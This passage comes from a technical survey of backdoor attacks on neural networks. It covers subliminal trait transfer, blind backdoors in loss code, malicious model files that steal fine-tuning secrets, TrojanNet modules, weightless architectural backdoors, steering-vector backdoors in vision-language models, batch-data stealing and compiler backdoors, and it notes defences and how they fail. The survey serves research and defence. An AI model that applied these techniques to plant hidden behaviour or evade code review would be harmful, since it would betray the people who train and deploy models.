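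Cloud and colleagues found that it worked when teacher and student started from the same base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Let the base model's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that produces the trait. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate the teacher's output on some input. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, the two outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. With squared error as the loss, a training step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The part of this movement that lies along the teacher's own change is

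$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \, \| J\Delta \|^2 \ge 0.$$

It is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore tends to move the student towards the trait.

The calculation no longer holds if the student has a different base model. The student's output already differs from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and $\Delta$ is a change to weights that the student does not have. Gradient matching has the same problem because its signal depends on the weights of one network, and another network has no corresponding weights.

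Other explanations also depend on a common starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait shifts the teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and that a student can trace the shift back to the trait only if its internal structure is very similar to the teacher's. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the effect comes from a few "divergence tokens", places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written something different.

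*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between two families of chat models, OLMo and Qwen. The table gives the share of answers in which the student showed the preference, with the student model's ordinary rate in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
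| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

In four of the six cases the preference became less common, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* found a similar result for an ability. A Qwen teacher that learned to count letters passed some of its skill to a student with the same base model. But a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on text from an ordinary Qwen model.

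The restriction has exceptions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that poisoned text from a model in one family also planted the intended preference in models from several other families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a broader result for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. It varied the starting weights, the order and content of the training text, and the model's size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them.

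The same paper reports that, in some models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried much of the preference, which may help explain how this is possible. These frequencies are a property of the text itself, like a sticker in a photograph, so a student can learn from them without sharing the teacher's starting weights. When the signal takes this form, the theory based on shared starting weights doesn't limit which models the signal can affect.

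## Malicious training code that works on whatever model is trained

A training program calls a network as a function that takes images and returns scores. An attacker who tampers with the program can therefore write a backdoor once and have it run on whatever network the victim trains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this attack "blind" because the attacker can't watch the code run or adjust it after deploying it.

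The attack targets the loss function, which already handles the model, the examples and their labels, and is easy to overlook. The three most popular PyTorch repositories each contained several complicated loss computations, and their automated tests checked the shape of the result but not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a backdoor to a copy of one of these, the transformers library, and the modified copy passed all the library's unit tests.

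### Making poison during training

Training processes examples in small batches. For each batch, the altered function computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ as usual. It then makes a triggered copy $x^* = \mu(x)$ of an example $x$ and gives it a label $y^* = \nu(x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct one. In the road-sign example, $\mu$ would paste on the yellow square and $\nu$ would always return "speed limit". The function computes a second loss, $\ell_{m^*}$, on the triggered copies and returns

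$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}.$$

The rest of the program updates the weights as usual. The malicious code can set $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ during training, whereas the poison rate of a poisoned dataset fixes the balance between the two losses in advance.

### Finding the balance automatically

If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network does its real job badly and the owner may notice. The right values depend on the victim's data and network. An attacker who controls the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't.

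Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code calculates them using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), a method for training one network on several tasks. If $g_m$ and $g_{m^*}$ are the gradients of the two losses, MGDA looks for the shortest combination of them:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1} \left\| \alpha_0\, g_m + \alpha_1\, g_{m^*} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1, \;\; \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0.$$

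With two losses, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{g_{m^*} \cdot (g_{m^*} - g_m)}{\| g_m - g_{m^*} \|^2},$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. When it falls inside, the combined gradient $d$ satisfies $d \cdot g_m = d \cdot g_{m^*} = \|d\|^2$. A small step against $d$ then lowers both losses by the same amount, unless $d$ is zero and no step can improve both.

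Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is three times as long. With equal weights, the backdoor loss would fall nine times as fast as the ordinary loss. MGDA sets $\alpha_0 = 0.9$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, so both losses fall at the same rate. Another network would have different gradients, so the same code would compute different values of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$.

The paper's evidence that MGDA works better than guessing the loss weights is modest. The test used a small network that reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors, one that adds the digits and one that multiplies them. With fixed, equal weights on the three losses, clean accuracy was 94.48%, and the backdoors gave the attacker's answer 93.13% and 94.03% of the time. With MGDA, the figures were 96.04%, 95.17% and 95.47%. The text gives the gain in clean accuracy as 3% or more, but the table shows 1.6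 percentage points. Equal weights are a crude guess, yet they also produced working backdoors here. The stronger argument for MGDA is that the same guess might fail on another network, but this comparison doesn't test that.

### Which networks it worked on

The table gives results before and after the attack. "Backdoor success" is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's intended answer.

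| Ordinary task | Network | Trigger and intended answer | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | ResNet-18 | Nine-pixel pattern: "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | ResNet-18 | Nine-pixel pattern: "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | ResNet-18 | One pixel: "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | ResNet-18 | A toy in the scene: "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
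| Reading two-digit numbers | Small convolutional network | Pixel patterns: sum or product of the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | ResNet-18 | One pixel: which of four people is present | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | RoBERTa, a text transformer | The name "Ed Wood": positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The rate in the last row overstates the backdoor's effect, because there are only two possible answers and the clean model already classified about half of the triggered reviews as positive. The face-counting result is more remarkable despite its lower rate, because the backdoor makes the network perform a different task, one that invades people's privacy.

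The general method worked on three very different architectures, but each task had its own triggers and labels, and the paper didn't run any task on more than one architecture. It came closest to reusing a complete backdoor with the nine-pixel pattern, which worked on ResNet-18 both when the network was trained from scratch and when it was fine-tuned with a different optimiser (the rule for updating weights). This is evidence that the backdoor doesn't depend on the starting weights or the training settings. However, the same supporting code detected when training was nearly finished on both ResNet-18 and the text model, so that the attack could wait until then and save computing time.

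There is little in the mechanism to suggest that the ImageNet code would fail on, say, VGG-16, but the paper doesn't test this.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, doesn't settle the matter either, because its analysis of architecture covers five other attacks. It also classes Blind Backdoors among attacks in which the attacker controls both the training process and the data. The attacker in the original paper has much less power than that, so a reader who relied on the benchmark's label would overestimate how much the attacker needs to know.

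### What code can do that a poisoned dataset can't

Malicious code can backdoor a model even when outsiders can't alter its training data, such as photographs from a company's own secure cameras. Inspecting the dataset won't reveal the attack, because the code creates copies of the examples with the trigger added during training. The code can also compute a suitable wrong answer for an example the attacker has never seen, as in the addition backdoor.

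The attacker also does not have to choose a poison rate. Loss code can make triggered copies in every batch, so it could in principle produce enough poisoned examples even for the small vision transformers on which BadNets failed at a low poison rate, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test any.

But the code still relies on several assumptions about the victim. The attacker must know the task and choose a trigger that suits the kind of data (white pixels are no use in photographs of the Arctic, for example). For the face-counting backdoor, the code must also identify who is in each training photograph, either from names in the metadata or by running its own face classifier.

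The attack code also makes some allowance for architecture. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using statistics from the whole batch, and a batch of identically labelled pictures can disrupt them. The code therefore checks for these layers and, if it finds any, adds the trigger to only some of the pictures. Networks with other unusual layers might need their own special cases.

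The training program must also give the loss code access to the model and the inputs, because the code has to run the network again on the triggered copies. How many models the loss code can affect depends on where it is in a library. Two of the three popular collections kept their loss computations in separate modules, but the transformers library computed the loss inside each model's code. A change to its RoBERTa code would affect only people training RoBERTa, even if the malicious lines would also work on a different model.

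The attack's extra computation takes time and memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead on the film-review model by attacking only a tenth of the batches and replacing half the examples in each, or 5% of examples overall. Clean accuracy was 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. To notice the slowdown, a user would have to know how long training should take, which varies widely with hardware and batch size.

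### Compromised model files and runtimes

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to other software that runs during training. They put the malicious code in the file that defines a language model's architecture, which people often download with the weights and run. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model.

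The victim fine-tunes the model on private data, and the file adds a hidden loss that makes the model memorise secrets such as passwords for online services. After the victim puts the model online, the attacker retrieves the secrets by sending it special queries. The backdoor leaks data instead of causing misclassification. As in the blind attack, the attacker has never seen the data, so the code has to find the secrets itself.

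The attacker recovered between 98.78% and 100% of the secrets the researchers had planted, across three tasks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). These models are closely related transformers, so the result is only weak evidence that the attack works on other architectures. The malicious file also comes with one publisher's model, so a victim who chose a different publisher's model would not receive it.

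There is better evidence that the attack does not depend on how the victim trains the model. On a smaller Llama model, Li and colleagues recovered every secret whether the victim fine-tuned all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They recovered 90.4% of the secrets when the victim used QLoRA, which also compresses the original weights.

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, hid their attack in an add-on for the runtime, the software that carries out a network's calculations on a particular chip. The add-on starts with no knowledge of the victim's architecture, weights or data, but can read much of this from memory once training begins. It needs an accomplice to put at least one specially marked poisoned picture in the training set. When the add-on recognises the mark, it feeds the picture back into later batches and enlarges its effect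 on the weights. If the original poison rate is $p_0$, the picture returns $k$ times and the add-on multiplies its gradient by $s$, the effective poison rate is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_0 \cdot k \cdot s.$$

With one poisoned picture and ResNet-18, this raised the ASR of BadNets from 0.3% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet. The paper also reports similar results on other models. (Its arithmetic is puzzling. It says that a factor of 1,000 lifts a single picture from 0.02% of the data to 20%, but one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures is 0.002%, which would become 2%. The paper's figures would be right for one class of 5,000.)

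Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind code uses the current gradients to balance the main task against the backdoor, so Rahaman and colleagues are unfair to it when they argue that earlier attacks can't react to the state of training. The add-on's advantages are that it can change gradients directly and track a particular image from one batch to the next. But it depends on the victim's runtime, so it can fail on different software even if it is independent of the network. ONNX Runtime gives add-ons broad access to gradients and weights during training, while PyTorch is more restrictive.

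### Defences aimed at training code

Most backdoor defences are meant for people who distrust their data or whoever trained their model, so someone training on trusted data has no obvious reason to use them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that their attack could evade all three families of defence they tested, including one that stopped ordinary data poisoning.

In 2020 they described manual code review as the only protection against malicious changes to open-source machine-learning frameworks. More recent evidence suggests that reviewers often miss such changes. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a training tool that secretly stores private training pictures in a model's weights, and 93.3% of participants in their user study failed to notice the malicious code. Four automated scanners and 30 reviews by AI models also missed the code written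 by Li and colleagues, who accept that someone who traced the data flow by hand might find it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed checking what the code does when it runs. A framework such as PyTorch calculates gradients from a computational graph, which records the operations that lead to the loss. Running the network again on copies of the inputs with the trigger added adds operations to this graph. In their defence, an expert checks and signs the graph of the clean program, and the user's software compares the graph from every training step with the signed one. It has to check every step because the attack can work even if it is active in only a few. Counting the loss terms isn't enough, since the malicious code can calculate a loss without calling the usual function.

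They built a prototype and showed that a clean and a backdoored ResNet-18 have different computational graphs, but they reported no detection rates. The defence would also take more work to maintain than the attack, because an attacker can write general loss code once, whereas an expert has to check and sign a different graph for each architecture.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the signed graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way for loss code to plant a backdoor without changing the graph, but the 2026 attacks aren't limited to the loss code. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes the model's code and so could supply a graph that already includes the malicious operations. The runtime add-on can alter gradients after the program has calculated them, when the loss graph is already complete. Rahaman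 and colleagues add that runtimes rearrange a network's operations to suit the hardware and software version, so the final graph has no single correct version to compare against.

Li and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. It reduced their attack's success to zero but also removed more than half of the improvement that the victim wanted from fine-tuning. They also warn that malicious model code could switch the protection off. Their most direct recommendation is to stop running publishers' code by default, and they also advise removing passwords and similar secrets from the data before training. Removing secrets would limit what a compromised program could steal, but it would not stop one that trains a network to misread road signs.

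## Components added to a network and backdoors in its structure

An attacker who can edit a network directly can install a finished backdoor, whereas one who poisons data or training code relies on the victim's training to build it. Gu and colleagues considered using a separate network to detect the trigger in BadNets but dropped the idea. Three years later, Tang and colleagues built such a network and called it TrojanNet.

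They write a backdoored model as

$$y = g(x)\,h(x) + f(x)\,\bigl(1 - h(x)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the original model, $h$ is a switch that goes from 0 to 1 when the input $x$ contains the trigger, and $g$ supplies the attacker's answer. A network trained on poisoned data learns $h$ and $g$ without anyone writing them down, and they end up tangled with $f$ in the same weights. In TrojanNet they stay separate. The attacker builds $h$ and $g$ once and connects them to whatever $f$ the victim has.

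### A tiny network beside the real one

TrojanNet's trigger is a 4-by-4 square of black and white pixels. Five of the 16 pixels are black, which allows $\binom{16}{5} = 4{,}368$ patterns, and each pattern can have its own target label.

The added module reads one fixed 4-by-4 region of the image and ignores the rest. It has four layers of eight neurons and one output for each trigger pattern. Tang and colleagues trained it to recognise these patterns and to set every output to zero for other black-and-white squares and random patches of photographs. After training, it recognised all the trigger patterns. On ordinary patches from five datasets, its outputs stayed below 0.0001 for 99.85% to 99.98% of the time.

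None of this training involves the victim's network, which Tang and colleagues call the target model and which acts as a host for the module. To attach the module, the attacker deletes the outputs for which the host has no label, connects the module to the image, and adds a final layer that merges the two sets of scores:

$$y_{\text{merge}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{host}}}{\tau}\right).$$

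Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the module contributes to the output, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly softmax exaggerates differences between the numbers. Tang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.7$ in every experiment and found that $\tau = 0.1$ worked well.

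Suppose the host network has ten classes and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "stop", with the other 0.1 spread evenly over the remaining nine. If the trigger for "speed limit" is present, the module's output for that class is 1. Softmax then receives $(0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.011)/0.1 \approx 7.03$ for "speed limit" and $(0.3 \times 0.9)/0.1 = 2.7$ for "stop". Since $e^{7.03}$ is about 1,130 and $e^{2.7}$ is about 15, the combined network predicts "speed limit" by a wide margin. Without the trigger, the module adds 0 to the score of every class.

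| Class | Host alone | Merged, with trigger | Merged, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (the host's answer) | 90% | 1.3% | 62% |
| Speed limit (the attacker's target) | 1.1% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Each of the other eight | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The attack doesn't depend on the host's layers. On clean input, the label cannot change while the module outputs zeros, because scaling all the host's scores by the same factor and applying softmax keeps them in the same order. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the module overrides the host even when the host gives another label a probability of 1, if the module's output is above $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43.

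The host's confidence does change, however, and the change grows with the number of classes. The same 90% would fall to about 26% for the 43 road signs and to about 1.5% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where no clean input could score above 2%. Tang and colleagues introduced the temperature to keep the probabilities credible, but the value they give can't do that with so many classes. An owner who checks only accuracy would miss the change, but a system that ignores answers below 50% confidence would stop working at once.

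### What Tang and colleagues measured

The table compares TrojanNet with the TrojanNet paper's versions of BadNets and the Trojaning Attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | BadNets, one target | Trojaning Attack, one target | TrojanNet, every label a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs (43 labels) | 97.0% | 97.4%, 0.3 | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.0 |
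| YouTube faces (1,283 labels) | 98.2% | 97.2%, 0.6 | 99.7%, 0.4 | 100%, 0.0 |
| PubFig faces (83 labels) | 87.9% | 98.4%, 3.4 | 99.5%, 1.4 | 100%, 0.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 93.7% | not tested | not tested | 100%, 0.1 |

The paper's text gives the accuracy loss as 0% on all four datasets, but its table shows a loss of 0.1 percentage points on two of them. The module failed to stay at zero on ordinary patches most often on those two datasets, which may explain the loss.

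TrojanNet's clearest advantage is that it can handle many targets. When Tang and colleagues gave BadNets eight targets instead of one, its ASR fell to 52.3% on road signs and 57.1% on PubFig, while TrojanNet's stayed at 100%. They suggest that the amount of poisoned data hurt BadNets, since each target needed poisoned pictures equal to a fifth of the training set. TrojanNet's module avoids this problem because its patterns and the host's task use separate weights. It also evaded both detection methods they tried.

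All the hosts were convolutional networks. The lack of other architectures is a less serious gap here than it would be for data poisoning, because the module bypasses the host's layers, while poisoned data has to work through them. The same module should also work in a transformer that classifies images, though the paper doesn't test one.

TrojanNet is more sensitive to the trigger's position because its module reads a fixed region of the image, so the attack works only when the trigger is near that region. To make the attack work elsewhere in the image, Tang and colleagues added another small network that finds the trigger and passes it to the module. The pattern must also remain recognizable to the module after any cropping and resizing by the victim's software.

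### The other TrojanNet

A different method from the same year has the same name. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hide a complete second model in the weights of the first. (This is not the Guo who co-wrote the overview of backdoor attacks.) A secret key determines a permutation $\pi$, which reshuffles the weights within each layer. In their normal order the weights $w$ do a public task, and in the shuffled order $w_\pi$ they do a secret one. Training minimises both losses together:

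$$L_{\text{public}}(w) + L_{\text{secret}}(w_\pi).$$

The two tasks interfere little with each other. Guo and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on four image datasets at once, each with its own ordering of the weights. It scored 93.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.45% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and lost at most 0.25 points on the other three. They also prove that deciding whether any reshuffling of a given network's weights performs a suspected secret task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

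Their example is an industrial spy who smuggles a company's private model out inside a public one. The key acts on the weights, so switching on the second model requires access to the file to reshuffle them, and a sticker in front of a camera can't do it. The method is also the opposite of model-agnostic, since the two models have to be trained together in one set of weights. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) still list it among backdoor attacks in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, and describe it as producing incorrect outputs under specific conditions. Because more than one method is called "TrojanNet", it is worth checking which one a claim concerns.

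### A detector with no weights

Tang and colleagues' detector module is itself a trained network, so it would disappear if the victim reset every weight in the combined model and retrained it on clean data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a detector that has no weights to reset.

One example of the design modifies AlexNet. Normally, AlexNet's convolutional layers pass their results to a pooling layer, which averages them down to a fixed size, and dense layers then choose the class. The attacker replaces the pooling layer with one that also takes the original image as input. If the image contains the trigger, the new layer adds numbers to the dense layers' input that are large enough to outweigh the real information.

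The direct path from the image is essential because the pixels don't depend on the network's weights. The attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will end up with, and so can't predict what a trigger will look like after a convolutional layer. Even retraining a network on the same data can change the order of its filters.

The first version looked for a block of white pixels. For a pixel value $p$ between −1 (black) and 1 (white), it computes $(e^{\beta p} - \delta)^\alpha$ with $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$. A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey one gives 0, and one halfway between the two gives only 0.013. But many ordinary photographs contain a patch of white, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched to a 3-by-3 checkerboard. The improved detector multiplies a measure of white by a measure of black:

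$$A = \text{avgpool}\bigl(e^{\beta \cdot \text{img}} - \delta\bigr)^{\alpha} \cdot \text{avgpool}\bigl(e^{-\beta \cdot \text{img}} - \delta\bigr)^{\alpha},$$

where avgpool averages over a small region. The product is large only where white and black pixels occur together. With the settings of the first version, and with the power taken before the average, a checkerboard gives about 12,000 and a completely white region about 2.

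Training can't change an exponential or an average, but it could still defeat the backdoor through the later layers. If the detector often fired on ordinary pictures, those layers would learn to subtract its effect, as they did in some of the designs. The detector's output therefore has to stay close to zero on the victim's training data, so that it has almost no effect on the loss and training does nothing to counteract it.

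An attacker has little reason to prefer this method if the victim uses the model exactly as supplied. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the best of 50 trained models for each attack. The "Handcrafted" attack edits a trained model's weights directly. The last row comes from a follow-up paper, *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024).

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
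|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| Langford and colleagues | 81.4% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is what guessing would give, so BadNets did just as well. (The two papers disagree about which network produced these figures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues name VGG-11, and Langford and colleagues, who repeat their numbers, name AlexNet.)

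The difference appears once the victim trains the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues backdoored a classifier of German road signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor gradually faded and the handcrafted one disappeared after one pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor remained. It also survived retraining from scratch on the face dataset mentioned earlier and on two others. In the paper's examples from the face dataset, which contains 12 celebrities, the retrained network classified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

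The attack was untargeted because the dense layers treat all classes alike and the attacker doesn't know their weights, so the attacker had not chosen Will Smith. In another experiment, Bober-Irizar and colleagues connected the detector to a single output of VGG-11. After they retrained the network from scratch on CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class it was. However, connecting the detector this way makes the final layer look odd, so the backdoor is easier to see.

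They also adapted a program that searches for good network layouts to look for backdoored ones. The trigger barely affected the resulting networks, and a few passes of fine-tuning removed what effect there was, so an unusual structure isn't enough to make a backdoor permanent.

### Any trigger, and any amount of retraining

The checkerboard detector had two weaknesses. It could recognise only one kind of pattern, and it leaked slightly on ordinary images, which cost some accuracy. Langford and colleagues removed both by building detectors from logic gates. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

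$$\text{NAND}(a, b) = \text{sign}\bigl((1 - a) + (1 - b)\bigr)$$

is 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any yes-or-no function can be assembled from NAND gates, so a suitable detector exists for any exact pattern of pixels, and it again has no weights.

Let $d(x)$ be such a detector, equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The simplest backdoor is

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr),$$

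which is the switch equation with $g = 0$. When the trigger is present, every output is zero, whatever the weights are. The gradient that training would use is

$$\nabla_\theta f^*(x) = \bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta f(x),$$

and this is zero too. Even an owner who somehow knew the trigger, and trained on triggered pictures with the correct labels, couldn't teach the network to ignore it.

When the trigger is absent, $f^*$ and $f$ have the same outputs and gradients. Langford and colleagues checked this by training networks with and without backdoors from the same random seed. The weights were identical to the last bit, so examining them alone would not reveal the backdoor.

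They sort architectural backdoors into twelve types by three properties. The detector may contain stored constants or only operations, and its signal may travel through the network's own layers, around them, or both. The attack may also be targeted or untargeted. They implemented all twelve on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Each had an attack success rate of 100%, and none reduced clean accuracy. Ten needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, and the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower. That one sends a targeted signal through the network's own layers, so it has to produce something those layers will classify as the target class.

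The detector can use the network's own scores instead of the image. Langford and colleagues added a detector of this kind to GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They could use the scores because the labels determine what each one means, whatever weights training produces. The attacker needs a point in the network where the meaning of the numbers doesn't depend on training.

The same design works on a network that has already been trained. Langford and colleagues put backdoors into the structure of a ResNet-18 with 92.96% accuracy and reloaded the old weights. Exact detectors did not reduce accuracy, and the leakiest of the deliberately imperfect ones reduced it by 2.2 percentage points.

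### Can people see the backdoor in the code?

An architectural backdoor is written in a file that people can read, so it might be easy to catch. Langford and colleagues tested this on 11 people from a university computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students.

First, the participants looked at the code of two networks for a minute each and chose one, without knowing that backdoors were involved. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose that network in 12 of 36 cases. The two networks also had different architectures, so this result does not necessarily mean that the participants sensed something was wrong. They mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and what they already knew. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, while four out of five preferred a backdoored Swin transformer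 to a clean MaxViT.

Next, participants had two minutes to examine a network that they knew might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 attempts on backdoored networks, or 37%. (The paper's table gives a total of 10, but its rows add up to 11. The text gives "10 out of 55", which also counts 25 attempts on clean networks.) Among the five backdoored networks that more than one person examined, the rate ranged from four out of five for EfficientNetV2 to one out of eight for GoogLeNet. Participants also reported something suspicious in 10 of the 25 attempts on clean networks, often blaming harmless code such as the lines that download pretrained weights.

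The study had so few participants that the exact percentages mean little, and Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. Two minutes is also far less than a professional reviewer would take. But the results make it hard to argue that someone would surely notice a backdoor.

### One architecture or many?

An architectural backdoor survives retraining with new weights and new data, but a victim who picks a different architecture avoids it. However, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, and later Langford and colleagues, write that an attacker can put such backdoors into arbitrary networks.

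Each structural backdoor belongs to one altered network definition, but its design can be adapted to almost any image classifier because it is only a few operations that read the input image and change something near the output. An attacker can reuse the trigger detector unchanged but has to connect it separately in each new architecture.

The argument that the design fits many architectures is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used only AlexNet and VGG-11. Langford and colleagues measured success rates on AlexNet and ResNet-18, always with a checkerboard trigger. They also wrote backdoors for six architectures, including a transformer, for a user study in which people inspected the code. Ma and colleagues also state that their attack can be added to any architecture, and they tested it on ResNet-18.

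The detector in Ma and colleagues' attack needs nothing from the network's weights, but it has a hidden dependence on how the victim's software prepares images. The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to see. The detector recognises it from the exact values produced when software divides each pixel by 255, the usual first step in PyTorch. If the software resized the picture first, those exact values would probably be lost.

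The number of victims depends more on how many people copy the altered file than on how many architectures the design fits. Langford and colleagues point out that PyTorch's own ResNet-18 code differs from both the original description and a popular community version. People are used to small discrepancies like these and seldom check them.

### Language models and shared batches

Detecting a trigger is easier still in a language model, because text reaches the model as a list of whole numbers, one for each token. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, attacked models that handle both pictures and text. Their detector is

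$$T(x) = \max_i \; \sigma\bigl(100\,(0.5 - |z_i - t|)\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is the number of the $i$-th token, $t$ is the number of the trigger token and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If any token matches, $\sigma$ receives 50 and $T$ is practically 1. Otherwise the closest token differs by at least 1, $\sigma$ receives at most −50 and $T$ is practically 0. The detector has no weights, so fine-tuning doesn't affect it, although it does assume that the model numbers its tokens in a particular way.

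The rest of the backdoor depends on the victim model's weights. When $T$ is 1, the altered model adds a fixed vector $s$ to the values in one of its middle layers. The attacker calculates $s$ by running two sets of prompts through the model, one that produces the desired behaviour and one that doesn't, and taking the difference between the average values:

$$s = \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{desired}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

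where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Another model stores information differently, so it needs its own $s$. Briglia and colleagues made two models refuse harmless requests, using just 32 pairs of prompts for each. They added the vector at layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at layer 24 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The ASR was 98.7% and 99.8% on two datasets for LLaVA, and 100% on both for Qwen. These results show a reusable detector with a payload that the attacker has to refit. (The trigger in this test was the word "image". Real users would type that so often that the owner would soon hear about the refusals.)

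In all the attacks described so far, the attacker changes the model's answer to a particular input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in a model's structure that affects other users' requests. Online services save computing time by running several users' requests through a model together as a batch, and each request should stay separate. A request with the trigger makes the model copy data from one place in the batch to another, so an attacker can receive the answer meant for another user or replace that user's answer with one of their own.

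Once the trigger is recognised, these two attacks always succeed, because they only move data in memory. They don't reveal what the other user wrote. To reveal it, Küchler and colleagues use a steering vector like the one above to make the model repeat the user's request before answering it, but this doesn't always work. In every version, the attacker's request must be in the same batch as the victim's.

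Copying data between requests doesn't depend on what a model has learned, and Küchler and colleagues argue that the attack also applies to vision models. Their detector, however, is tied to the model's learned values. It adds up some of the first layer's outputs for the start of a prompt and compares the sum with a constant, which the attacker obtains by running the trigger phrase through the same model. Fine-tuning that changed the first layer could therefore disable the trigger.

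The separation between users can also fail without an attacker. Küchler and colleagues found more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which one request could influence another by accident. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which compresses numbers while the model runs.

### Compilers and digital signatures

Before a network is used, a program called a compiler usually translates it into instructions for a particular kind of chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) inserts the backdoor at this stage. As Küchler and colleagues describe it, a compromised compiler turns a harmless model into a malicious one. The owner could inspect the data, training code, weights and architecture and find nothing, because the backdoor isn't in any of them yet. In principle, the same compiler could affect every architecture it translates, but a victim who used a different compiler wouldn't be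 affected.

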